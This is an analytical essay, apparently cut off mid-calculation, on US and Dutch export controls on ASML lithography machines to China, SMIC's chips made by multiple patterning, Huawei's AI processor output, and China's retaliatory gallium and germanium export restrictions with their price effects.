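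Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, from January 2020, gives the fullest account of what followed, though it relies largely on unnamed officials. The administration first looked for a way to block the sale under American law. At the time, the United States could require a licence for many high-tech goods made abroad if American components made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited ASML's machine and, according to one source, found that it fell below the threshold. The light source came from San Diego, but the optics, the laser and many other parts came from outside the United States.

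The decision therefore belonged to the Dutch. Lithography machines are on the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which the United States, the Netherlands and about 40 other countries coordinate exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement replaced COCOM, the West's stricter Cold War system, in 1996. Its members agree on what to control, but each government decides on its own licences and none can veto another's. A Dutch foreign ministry spokeswoman said the government had sovereign discretion over its licences.

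American officials set out to persuade the Dutch government instead. Defence officials from the two countries discussed the security risks at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019. During a visit in June, Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. The licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where officials raised the issue again and gave him a classified intelligence report on what could follow if China acquired the technology. Soon afterwards, the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence.

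IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* places Rutte's change of mind earlier, before the licence ran out. The dates in the Dutch public licence database fit either version. In both, the government announced no ban, and ASML said in January 2020 that it was still waiting for an answer to its new application. Chinese officials also avoided declaring a policy on rare earths in 2010, but the Dutch licensing requirement was public, so ASML knew which rule was stopping the machine.

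Officials wanted to deny China the ability to make the fastest processors, which have military as well as civilian uses. China was spending tens of billions of dollars to catch up with foreign chipmakers. Pompeo asked allies not to endanger "our shared security interest". Reuters mentions commercial pressure on Rutte to let the sale proceed but no Chinese threat to retaliate. If China threatened retaliation in private, that did not change the outcome.

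The plan depended on how much a chipmaker needed EUV, which varied with the node. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* counts up to 34 patterning steps at 7 nm with immersion DUV, against nine with EUV. Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world* estimates that a chipmaker without EUV might need as many as 100 steps at 5 nm. Officials could therefore expect the ban to make 7 nm chips costlier for China and to do much more harm at later generations. The ban left China's existing supply in place, since ASML could still ship older machines and expected its Chinese sales to rise in 2020.

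The arrangement depended on the Dutch government's continued cooperation. IEP Bocconi says Washington doubted the Dutch would withhold the licence forever and wanted firmer control. By late 2019 the Commerce Department was already considering a threshold below 25% in some cases.

### ASML's position in late 2026

ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and planned at least 60 for 2026, according to *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* (Jacobs, 2026). In October, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) reported that ASML aims to raise annual shipments of its standard model by another 30% in 2027, to about 85. In the third quarter of 2026 it sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion, or about $270 million each. Reuters' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*, from September, gives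 a price of $200 million for a standard machine and $400 million for the newer high-aperture model, so the quarter's sales probably included several high-aperture machines.

The current standard model, the NXE:3800E, prints 195 wafers an hour, or 220 to 230 after upgrades. In February 2026 ASML's strongest commercial source produced 600 watts, and the company showed that a 1,000-watt version could work (van Gerven (2026), *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*). The stronger source fires at 100,000 tin droplets a second instead of 60,000. It should reach factories by 2030 and allow 330 wafers an hour, according to heise online's *ASML will shoot tin droplets 300,000 times per second*. At that rate each wafer takes 11 seconds. The machines of 2016 to 2018 apparently spent 15 seconds per wafer on overhead alone, so ASML needs much faster stages as well as a brighter source. Substrate,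 Tau Systems and xLight are working on other ways to make the light, and at least xLight intends to feed it into ASML's scanners rather than replace them.

High-aperture machines raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which by the resolution formula reduces the finest half-pitch from 13 nanometres to about 8. They expose only half the usual field, a drawback for AI processors that nearly fill a whole field. Memory chips are smaller, which ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gave as one reason memory makers could adopt the machines more easily. ASML announced in July, in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), that Intel was using the machines for some of its processors, the first logic chips made with them in volume. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to follow in 2028 and TSMC in 2030.

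ASML expects to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers are already asking about machines for 2030. It can therefore sell the EUV machines it cannot sell to China to someone else, so the ban costs it almost no sales for now. But ASML still sells older machines to China, which accounts for about a fifth of its revenue in 2026, none of it from EUV machines.

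## 2020 to 2026: Chinese chips made without EUV

After the Dutch refusal of 2019, Chinese chipmakers could still buy immersion machines and use them to make finer chips by multiple patterning. American officials spent the next five years trying to restrict that route too, with help from the Dutch and Japanese governments, but only partly succeeded. By 2026 SMIC was shipping processors about as dense as TSMC's 6 nm chips, using Dutch machines that Chinese firms had bought legally.

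### The controls

| Date | Measure | What it covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | US Entity List entry for Huawei, then licensing of chips made for it with American technology | Huawei's supply from TSMC and other foreign factories | The machines that SMIC used |
| December 2020 | US Entity List entry for SMIC | American goods needed only for 10 nm and below, including EUV | ASML's immersion machines; other American tools case by case |
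| October 2022 | US rules on advanced factories | American tools and staff at Chinese factories making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or advanced memory | Dutch and Japanese immersion machines |
| July–September 2023 | Japanese and Dutch licensing | ASML's NXT:2000i and newer models; a list of Japanese equipment | ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| October 2023 | Further US rules | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for a few advanced factories | The same two models for other Chinese buyers |
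| September 2024 | Wider Dutch licensing | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for any Chinese buyer | Whatever sales the Dutch government licensed |
| December 2024 | Further US rules | Tools and software for multiple patterning, stacked memory, 140 more companies | Dutch and Japanese exporters, which had their own governments' rules |

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive American goods. Huawei's biggest loss came in 2020, when the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that any manufacturer made for Huawei with American technology (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Until then, Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers and the only customer for its first EUV process (Ahmad and Wagner, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026).

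The US added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, in the Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020). Officials were to presume denial of license applications only for goods "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, according to the law firm Cooley's *US Government Imposes Export Restrictions* (2020). Little equipment met that description, because the same machine can print wafers for both 28 nm and 7 nm chips.

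The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, issued on 7 October 2022, applied to factories rather than named firms. Any American item, even an ordinary one, needed a licence if an advanced Chinese factory would use it to make chips, according to a JD Supra legal summary. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* explains that American citizens and companies also needed a licence to service foreign equipment there. But ASML and its Japanese competitors could still ship their own machines. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* argues that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment alone, but could have restored its supply in a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The three governments reportedly reached an informal agreement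 in January 2023.

The Dutch rule that followed covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better, meaning the NXT:2000i and its successors. ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect them from 2024 onward, according to a Reuters report in XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. The government also partly revoked an existing licence for two newer models, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

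Washington then unilaterally restricted the older NXT:1980i. In October 2023 it abolished, for certain lithography systems, the minimum share of American content needed for its export rules to apply, a threshold that had kept ASML's EUV machine outside those rules, as the South China Morning Post's *How latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link* reported. The dispute over who should license the NXT:1980i ended a year later, when the Dutch government added it and the NXT:1970i to its own export control list. ASML now applies to The Hague instead of Washington for licenses to export both machines, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

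Each delay between an American rule and its Dutch or Japanese counterpart gave Chinese firms time to stockpile equipment. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the delay was usually six months, that some matching rules never came, and that Chinese buyers rushed through orders for years' worth of equipment. Licensing has not ended the sales. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays a Financial Times report that most Chinese buyers can still buy the less advanced immersion models.

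### How multiple patterning works

The finest pitch an immersion machine can print in a single exposure is 76 nanometres, where pitch is twice the half-pitch. The most direct way to print finer lines is to split them between two exposures. The factory prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer with fresh resist, shifts the pattern sideways by half a pitch and adds the lines in between. If the second exposure lands 3 nanometres off target, half of the gaps become 3 nanometres too narrow and the other half 3 nanometres too wide.

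Self-aligned double patterning avoids that problem by creating both sets of lines from one exposure:

1. The factory prints lines at a pitch of 76 nanometres and etches them into a temporary material.
2. It covers them with a thin, even film.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from all flat surfaces and leaves it standing on the sides of each line.
4. It dissolves the temporary lines. Two thin walls remain where each one stood, so the pitch is now 38 nanometres.
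5. It etches the layer below, using the walls as a mask.

Quadruple patterning uses the walls as temporary lines and repeats the process, which halves the pitch again to 19 nanometres. The walls form closed loops around the original lines, so the factory needs further, accurately placed exposures to cut them into separate wires. Errors in the film's thickness also make the spacing uneven.

Ahmad and Wagner of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis saw these methods when they sliced through a Huawei phone processor that SMIC had made. Its second and third wiring layers had pitches of 38 and 40 nanometres, at the limit of double patterning. The lowest layer had a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, which requires quadruple patterning, and its wires alternated in width between 21.5 and 24 nanometres. TSMC's 6 nm process, which can use EUV, reaches similar density with a wider pitch of about 40 nanometres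 in its lowest layer.

### What the extra steps cost

A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, estimates that the dozen or so finest layers need two to four immersion exposures each. That adds 12 to 36 exposures per wafer. The machines China mostly buys print at least 275 wafers an hour, or one every 13 seconds, so even 36 extra exposures take only about eight minutes. Most of the cost comes from the steps before and after each exposure. Every exposure needs its own coating and developing, and usually its own etching, cleaning and measurement. Each of these steps can leave a particle or a misaligned pattern.

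Random alignment errors accumulate as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a finished feature depends on four independent steps, each typically 2 nanometres off:

total error = √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 nanometres

In the lowest wiring layer of SMIC's chip, the gaps between wires are about 10 nanometres wide, so a connection 4 nanometres out of place has lost much of its margin before it touches the wrong wire. A single step would have contributed only 2 nanometres of error.

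Defects matter most for large chips. If they fall at random and any one of them ruins a chip, then

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, applied this to a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 square millimetres. Assuming 70% of these processors work, the defect density is −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or 0.26 per square centimetre. The table extends the calculation to Huawei's Ascend AI processors, whose logic is split between two pieces of silicon, or dies. The last column doubles the defect density to show the possible effect of a longer, more error-prone process.

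| Die | Area | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.52 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
| Ascend 950, one of two dies | about 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
| Ascend 910C, one of two dies | about 665 mm² | 18% | 3% |
| Near the largest possible die | 800 mm² | 12% | 2% |

Doubling the defect density squares the yield. The resulting loss is fairly small for a phone processor but much greater for a large AI chip. Actual losses are somewhat smaller because designers can switch off a faulty section of an AI chip and sell the rest. Still, the formula helps explain why Huawei moved from two dies of 665 square millimetres in its 2025 processor to two of about 400 in the 2026 model, a change Epoch AI attributes to SMIC's yields.

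### What SMIC has made

SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips in 2022, but they drew far less attention than the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone a year later. Huawei had been buying processors from Qualcomm that American controls limited to 4G. The new phone used Huawei's own Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made with its second-generation 7 nm process, N+2.

A third generation, N+3, appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9030 at the end of 2025. TechInsights judged it significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for TSMC's 6 nm process. Much of SMIC's density came from design changes that pack transistors closer together, such as placing electrical contacts directly above them. Despite this density, the chip performs far worse than Apple's, whose low-power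 core is 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

Ahmad and Wagner think a fourth generation could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, which TSMC introduced in 2020. To reach that density, SMIC would need quadruple patterning on more layers, which would raise costs and leave less room for error.

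Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields, and outside estimates are low. Fedasiuk and Torres put the yield of SMIC's 5 nm process as low as 20% and its cost 40–50% above TSMC's. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a September 2026 estimate from the Center for a New American Security of 26% for SMIC's 7 nm chips, against 90% for TSMC's. Heffernan does not say how large a chip the estimate assumes, and by the formula above, chip size greatly affects yield. For an Ascend die, 26% would be consistent with the yields in the table's first column. The evidence for a large gap with TSMC is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular yield.

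Estimates of volume vary more. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called those figures conservative. The Standard's *News of SMIC's bid to double 7 nm chip production* reported a plan to double 7 nm capacity in 2026 alone, which from the same base would mean 90,000. SMIC is also no longer the only producer, which makes controls that name it less effective. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, the country's second-largest contract chipmaker. Hua Hong has reportedly begun 7 nm production with Huawei's involvement, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

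### The immersion machines in China

Chinese factories own several hundred of ASML's immersion machines, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. They attribute 70% of the 129 machines ASML shipped worldwide in 2024 to Chinese buyers, or about 90 machines worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Each machine could make 2.4 million exposures a year if it ran without pause. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the 2024 purchases alone could support several million 7 nm wafers a year.

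SMIC's actual advanced capacity was closer to half a million wafers a year at the end of 2025, according to Patel and colleagues' figures. Not all of the difference is spare capacity, since machines stop for maintenance and many of them went to factories making memory or older chips. But the difference suggests that a shortage of lithography machines did not limit SMIC's output.

Chinese engineers have also been improving their existing machines. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that factories had bought better wafer stages, lenses and sensors on the secondary market, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. These parts mainly improve overlay, the alignment between successive patterns, which is the machines' weakness in multiple patterning. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* adds that SMIC was among the firms involved and that some parts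 were reverse-engineered. No published measurement shows how much the upgrades improved accuracy.

The machines still depend on ASML for much of their upkeep. They need specialised maintenance about every six months, and Fedasiuk and Torres say that ASML often does this on site in China. The Dutch government requires a licence for spare parts and software updates on any restricted model, including machines sold before the restrictions, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*. The government can therefore make China's existing machines harder to run without a new law.

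ASML's servicing of machines in China gives the Netherlands a better deterrent than its EUV policy does. China has no EUV machines to lose, but its factories would lose output if ASML's engineers stopped coming. The Dutch government can credibly promise to keep them coming if China behaves. How quickly output would fall is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories have prepared for a cut-off by hiring third-party engineers and buying grey-market parts, partly because the MATCH Act would ban servicing at the main Chinese chipmakers.

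### AI processors and the memory bottleneck

Most versions of Huawei's Ascend processor combine logic dies from a factory like SMIC's with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic and feed it data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, when Nvidia will make 5.9 million of its own, more powerful processors. Epoch also estimates output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that could do as much arithmetic. Its 2026 estimates are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

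Huawei's output up to 2025 is a poor guide to what China could manufacture itself. TSMC made more than 2.9 million of Huawei's Ascend dies, which Patel and colleagues say breached the controls, and Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers through a shell company. Chinese buyers had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung shipped seven million of those in the month between Washington's announcement of memory controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline.

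Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile and much of Huawei's easily obtained supply to be gone by the end of 2026. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's production would drop in 2026, because CXMT, China's main maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), could supply only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch now expects output to nearly double. Huawei avoided the drop largely by redesigning its product. Half of the 2026 processors use slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity, which limits them mainly to reading the prompt, an early stage of answering a query. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

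By a rough calculation, these chips need little of SMIC's capacity. About 143 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on a wafer, and at a 35% yield 50 of them work, enough for 25 processors. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch's estimate for 2026 would therefore take about 43,000 wafers, less than one month of the capacity Patel and colleagues forecast for the year. At twice the defect density, they would take two months of capacity. Packaging losses would raise both figures, but not enough to make logic dies the limit on production. Chinese negotiators apparently saw the problem the same way, because in the 2025 trade talks they asked Washington to relax its HBM controls and did not ask for lithography machines.

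Fedasiuk and Torres consider logic the most important bottleneck, which may prove right later in the decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's supply of usable HBM to fall from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times, partly because SMIC's best process is half as dense as the one Nvidia will use for its latest processors. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking logic dies vertically, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030.

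Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, shows the consequences. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, supported by 170 megawatts of power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch's November comparison put this at 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The Horinger site contains about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Many 910Cs contain TSMC logic and Korean memory, so the gap would probably be wider if Huawei had relied only on Chinese factories.

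Washington could also narrow the gap by allowing companies to sell China finished processors. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 processors in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Controls on machines therefore limit China's AI computing only while chip exports are also controlled.

### Did the controls slow China or push it to replace ASML?

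Huawei's phones are some of the clearest evidence of delay. Its last flagship processor from TSMC, in 2020, used a 5 nm process with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. Its best phone processor five years later used a process almost a fifth less dense. Most of this loss came from the rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC, but SMIC could not make up the difference without EUV. Even with unrestricted access to machines, China would have needed years to learn to use them, so the lithography controls cannot explain the whole gap.

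The opposing argument is that the restrictions gave China a reason to build what it had been content to buy. DW says they accelerated a push for self-reliance that began years earlier. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a Chinese government roadmap from September 2015 that set a target of making half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines at home before 2020. Subsidies and targets therefore cannot be attributed to the controls, and China was still relying on ASML when the controls began.

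Chinese customers have changed their behaviour. SMIC is now testing a Chinese immersion machine, according to TrendForce, and Huawei is investing across the lithography supply chain and helping suppliers get their machines into factories, according to TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. The controls very probably caused much of this change, but so far it is limited to investment and trials, while the delay is visible in the chips on sale. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's installed machines still produce every advanced chip China makes.

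Gaps in the controls let China buy hundreds of immersion machines, and SMIC used such machines to make the chips that Washington wanted to prevent. The sales also kept Chinese factories dependent on Dutch parts and engineers and gave them less reason to switch to local machines. A complete ban would have removed that dependence. Dutch and American officials who want to stop China from making advanced chips therefore have reason to cut off servicing now. Those who want leverage against China's mineral controls have reason to continue servicing the machines and keep a cutoff as a threat.

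## 2023 to early 2025: gallium and germanium

The Dutch government published its licensing rule for ASML's newer immersion machines on 30 June 2023. Three days later MOFCOM announced that Chinese companies would need licences to export gallium and germanium from 1 August. The ministry said the measure did "not target any specific country", but according to CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths*, most observers saw it as retaliation for the Dutch rule and similar American and Japanese ones. In 2010 Chinese officials had denied holding back rare earths, but they published the 2023 restriction, and by the end of 2024 they had named the United States as its target.

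### By-products that others stopped making

Neither metal is rare in the ground. Schnebele estimates that the world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, while the world produced only about 900 tonnes in 2025. But a tonne of bauxite contains only about 50 grams of gallium, worth $12 at the Chinese price of June 2023, which is too little to justify mining the ore for gallium alone.

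Refineries collect gallium while turning bauxite into alumina, the oxide from which smelters make aluminium. They dissolve the ore in hot caustic soda. Gallium is chemically similar to aluminium, so it dissolves too, but much of it stays in the liquid when the alumina crystallises out. Refineries reuse the liquid many times, so the gallium builds up. They then capture the gallium on a resin, wash it off and recover the metal with an electric current.

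Many large alumina refineries could add this equipment. China's did so because the authorities encouraged state-owned producers such as Chalco to install it as the country came to dominate aluminium. Their gallium flooded the market from about 2010, and sharp price swings drove out most producers elsewhere. Kazakhstan stopped in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. The United States had already stopped in 1987. China can now make 1,600 tonnes a year, nearly twice what it produces, so any newcomer risks a sudden glut. One Chinese company, Sunresin, makes as much as 90% of the specialised resin, according to CSIS.

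Germanium comes from the residues of zinc smelting and from the ash of certain coals. China has less control over its supply than over gallium's. Kitco's *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Project Blue that China supplied 68.6% of the world's germanium in 2025, somewhat above the trade-press figure of 60%. Belgium, Canada, Germany and Russia also refine or recycle it. A mine in Alaska sends germanium-bearing zinc concentrate to a Canadian refinery, but the owners of a similar mine in Tennessee suspended work in November 2023, three months after the Chinese licences took effect.

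### In chips and weapons

Gallium is useful mainly in compounds. Electrons move faster through gallium arsenide than through silicon, so it suits amplifiers that work at very high radio frequencies, such as those that send a phone's signal to the mast. The band gap of gallium nitride, the energy needed to free an electron, is about three times that of silicon, so transistors made of it survive higher voltages and temperatures.

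Gallium nitride is useful in military radar, whose antennas often contain hundreds or thousands of small modules with their own amplifiers. It gets more power out of each module, so a radar can be smaller or track targets from farther away. The same property allows compact, efficient power converters in electric cars and data centres. Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium compounds in many defence applications.

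Germanium is transparent to the infrared light that warm objects give off and bends it strongly, so it makes good lenses for thermal cameras and night-vision sights. In optical fibre, a little germanium dioxide raises the refractive index of the glass core above that of the surrounding glass, so light that strikes the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back into the core. Chipmakers also grow thin layers of silicon-germanium in some transistors, and satellite makers use germanium wafers as the base for solar cells.

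Other infrared materials, including zinc selenide and chalcogenide glass, bend light differently from germanium. Jessica DeGroote Nelson of the American company Edmund Optics told Reuters that there was no one-to-one substitute for germanium and that switching would mean redesigning products.

AI processors consist mainly of silicon, so China's restrictions on gallium and germanium did little to slow production of the processors that American rules keep out of China. The restrictions did put pressure on radar, optics and power electronics.

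### From licences to a ban

| Date | Chinese measure | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch rule on immersion machines |
| October 2023 | Licences for graphite, used in battery electrodes | New American chip rules, three days earlier |
| September 2024 | Licences for antimony | No single trigger |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | New American chip rules, one day earlier |
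| January 2025 | Controls on technology for extracting gallium, as reported by CSIS | No single trigger |
| 4 February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products | New American tariffs |

The notice of 3 December 2024 had two main clauses. The first prohibits the "export of dual-use items to US military users or for military-end uses", as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times puts it in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). This clause covers everything on China's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The second "generally" prohibited sales of the four named materials to any American buyer and tightened checks on graphite. MOFCOM suspended the second clause in November 2025, but the military clause has stayed in force. The notice also made anyone, in any country, liable for passing the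 goods on to the United States.

The licences did not deter Washington, which issued new chip rules three months after the first licensing announcement and another set in December 2024. American officials were not very alarmed by the threat. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a CSIS audience late that year that buyers could find gallium elsewhere. The ban did not make Washington withdraw the December rules that had provoked it, but it did show that China could respond to a new American control within a day.

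### Exports and prices

China's exports of both metals have collapsed. According to Tolcin, germanium metal exports from January to September fell from 36.7 tonnes in 2023 to 18.8 tonnes in 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in 2025. Some of the 2024 drop reflects unusually high sales in 2023, when buyers stocked up before the licences took effect. Gallium exports fell later and further. Hart and Funaiole report in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that China's total exports of unwrought gallium dropped 94% in 2025.

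At first the ban changed less than its wording suggested, because direct gallium sales to the United States had almost disappeared from Chinese customs data in 2023. A European trader told Fastmarkets, a price-reporting agency, that China had just "officialized something that they were already doing". Gallium prices in Rotterdam did not move that week. The ban had a larger effect in 2025, and its clause on third countries is a likely cause. A Japanese or German company that resold Chinese gallium to an American customer now risked losing its own supply. In May 2025 China also brought together more than ten ministries, including the Ministry of State Security, to crack down on smuggling.

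The table shows how far the price of gallium outside China has diverged from the price in China. The Chinese prices come from Schnebele. The prices outside China come from CSIS for 2023 and 2025, Fastmarkets for 2024, Hart and Funaiole for April 2026 and Argus (2026) for May 2026. The last row uses Bloomberg figures cited by 王 (2026) in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*.

| Date | Outside China, per kg | Inside China, per kg |
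|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023, before the licences | Under $275 | $240 |
| Autumn 2024 | $470–550 | $420 |
| May 2025 | $687 | Falling |
| April 2026 | $1,850 | Steady |
| 12 May 2026 | $2,300–2,500 | – |
| November 2026 | 12 times the Chinese price | – |

The agencies use different delivery terms, so small differences in the table mean little. CSIS also found that the foreign price was nearly double the Chinese price in early 2024, so the gap narrowed for a while before it widened. Without export controls, traders would buy in China and sell abroad until the two prices nearly met. The twelvefold gap shows how few shipments MOFCOM lets through. It also lets Chinese makers of gallium nitride chips pay much less for their raw material than foreign competitors do. Hart and Funaiole suggest this advantage may be one reason the licences remain so scarce.

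Germanium's average European price rose similarly, from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025. Kitco reported that by September 2026, gallium and germanium prices were nine to ten times their 2023 levels.

### Rerouting and recycling

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in the first year of the ban, from 11 tonnes in 2024 to about 25 tonnes in 2025. Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia supplied most of it, and China's share fell below 5%, from about 38% in 2022. Hart and Funaiole think factories recovered most of this metal from chip-production waste, so it originally came from China.

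Some of the trade was smuggling. In July 2025 an American company reported that Chinese suppliers were labelling gallium as other materials and sending it through third countries. Gallium is easy to hide and valuable in small amounts. Twenty kilograms takes up about three and a half litres and sold for nearly $50,000 abroad in May 2026. Customs records are consistent with rerouting. American data showed gallium of Chinese origin arriving until March 2025, long after direct shipments had disappeared from China's own figures. Carnegie Endowment researchers also judged that buyers were probably getting around the controls through other countries.

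The 25 tonnes probably overstates what reached American factories. Reported consumption stayed at about 19 tonnes, and users' stocks did not grow. Traders or companies outside the survey may have stored the rest. Some of the metal may have crossed the border more than once, because suppliers move it between their own plants in Canada and the United States.

Gallium arsenide wafers may be a more serious weakness for the United States than gallium metal. American imports of the wafers fell from 424 tonnes in 2022 to 163 tonnes in 2023 and about 110 tonnes in 2025. The 2025 imports were worth $120 million, eight times as much as the imported metal. The licences cover wafers as well as metal and may have contributed to the fall, but 2022 was an unusually strong year and weaker demand may explain part of the decline.

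### Who ran short

Companies that make gallium and germanium products reported trouble long before makers of finished goods. AXT, which produces gallium arsenide wafers in China, generally received permits to export to customers in Asia and Europe, but had received none for the United States when it reported its results for the last quarter of 2025. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American gallium supplier, said a lack of scrap to recycle was holding back its growth. South Korean companies told CSIS that they had waited months for licences and that MOFCOM had refused some applications.

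American manufacturers described "acute" shortages of germanium in an April 2025 industry survey, S&P Global reported. Makers of infrared optics have had particular difficulty. One told Reuters that it had halved its use of germanium in 18 months by switching to substitutes where it could, and that its customers would pay the higher prices if it could find the metal. Other buyers order germanium before they have finished designing the product that will contain it. Antimony supply problems had a more visible effect when Henkel, a German adhesives maker, told customers that it could not meet its delivery obligations.

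No major producer of radar or chips has publicly reported stopping a production line for lack of gallium. This is weak evidence that supplies are secure, because defence companies have reasons to keep such problems quiet. It does suggest that stocks and recycled metal have so far made up for much of the lost supply.

### The Geological Survey's model

The $3.4 billion estimate for the loss of both metals comes from a model that Nassar and colleagues built before the ban. They assumed that China would stop all exports for a year. They subtracted China's net exports, which were about 159 tonnes of gallium and 35 tonnes of germanium in 2022, from the supply outside China. They then added stocks and spare production capacity elsewhere and calculated the price at which the remaining supply would meet demand.

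The answer depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and producers react to price. For gallium, they estimated an elasticity of demand of −0.53, meaning that a 10% price rise cuts purchases by about 5%. For germanium it was only −0.245. The drop in the amount bought then follows from the price increase:

fall in quantity = 1 − (new price / old price)^(elasticity of demand)

A total cut-off would raise the foreign price of gallium to about 2.58 times its old level and that of germanium by 26%:

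gallium: 1 − 2.58^(−0.53) ≈ 39.5%

germanium: 1 − 1.26^(−0.245) ≈ 5.5%

Germanium buyers would lose much less because other countries refine it and hold stocks, which alone could offset a cut of up to 58% in China's exports.

The researchers then assumed that American users would lose the same proportion as everyone else. They used tables of what 405 American industries buy from one another. With an optimisation program, they searched for the industry outputs that were closest to the original levels but still possible with the reduced supply of metal. Since only part of the chip industry uses gallium, they capped the share of the industry's output that a shortage could affect directly.

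In the central estimate, losing gallium alone would cost $3.1 billion and losing germanium alone $0.4 billion. The two figures add up to slightly more than the joint loss because some industries would suffer from either shortage. Higher metal prices account for only 6% of the gallium loss. The rest comes from goods that companies could not make, since the metal costs very little compared with the products that need it.

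Chip manufacturers would bear 46.5% of the gallium loss, and makers of circuit boards, car electronics and computers much of the rest. CSIS's $8 billion figure for gallium is the model's high case, not its central estimate.

### Where the estimate falls short

By May 2025 gallium cost about 2.5 times as much in Rotterdam as before the licences, in line with the forecast. Its price then kept climbing, and germanium rose far more than the forecast 26%. Demand for both metals has grown, and the controls have lasted over three years, whereas the model covers only one.

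The model also relied on a recovery in production outside China that did not happen. Nassar and colleagues estimated that gallium producers would raise output by about 4% for each 10% rise in price. At 2.58 times the old price, this implies:

extra output = 2.58^0.40 − 1 ≈ 46%

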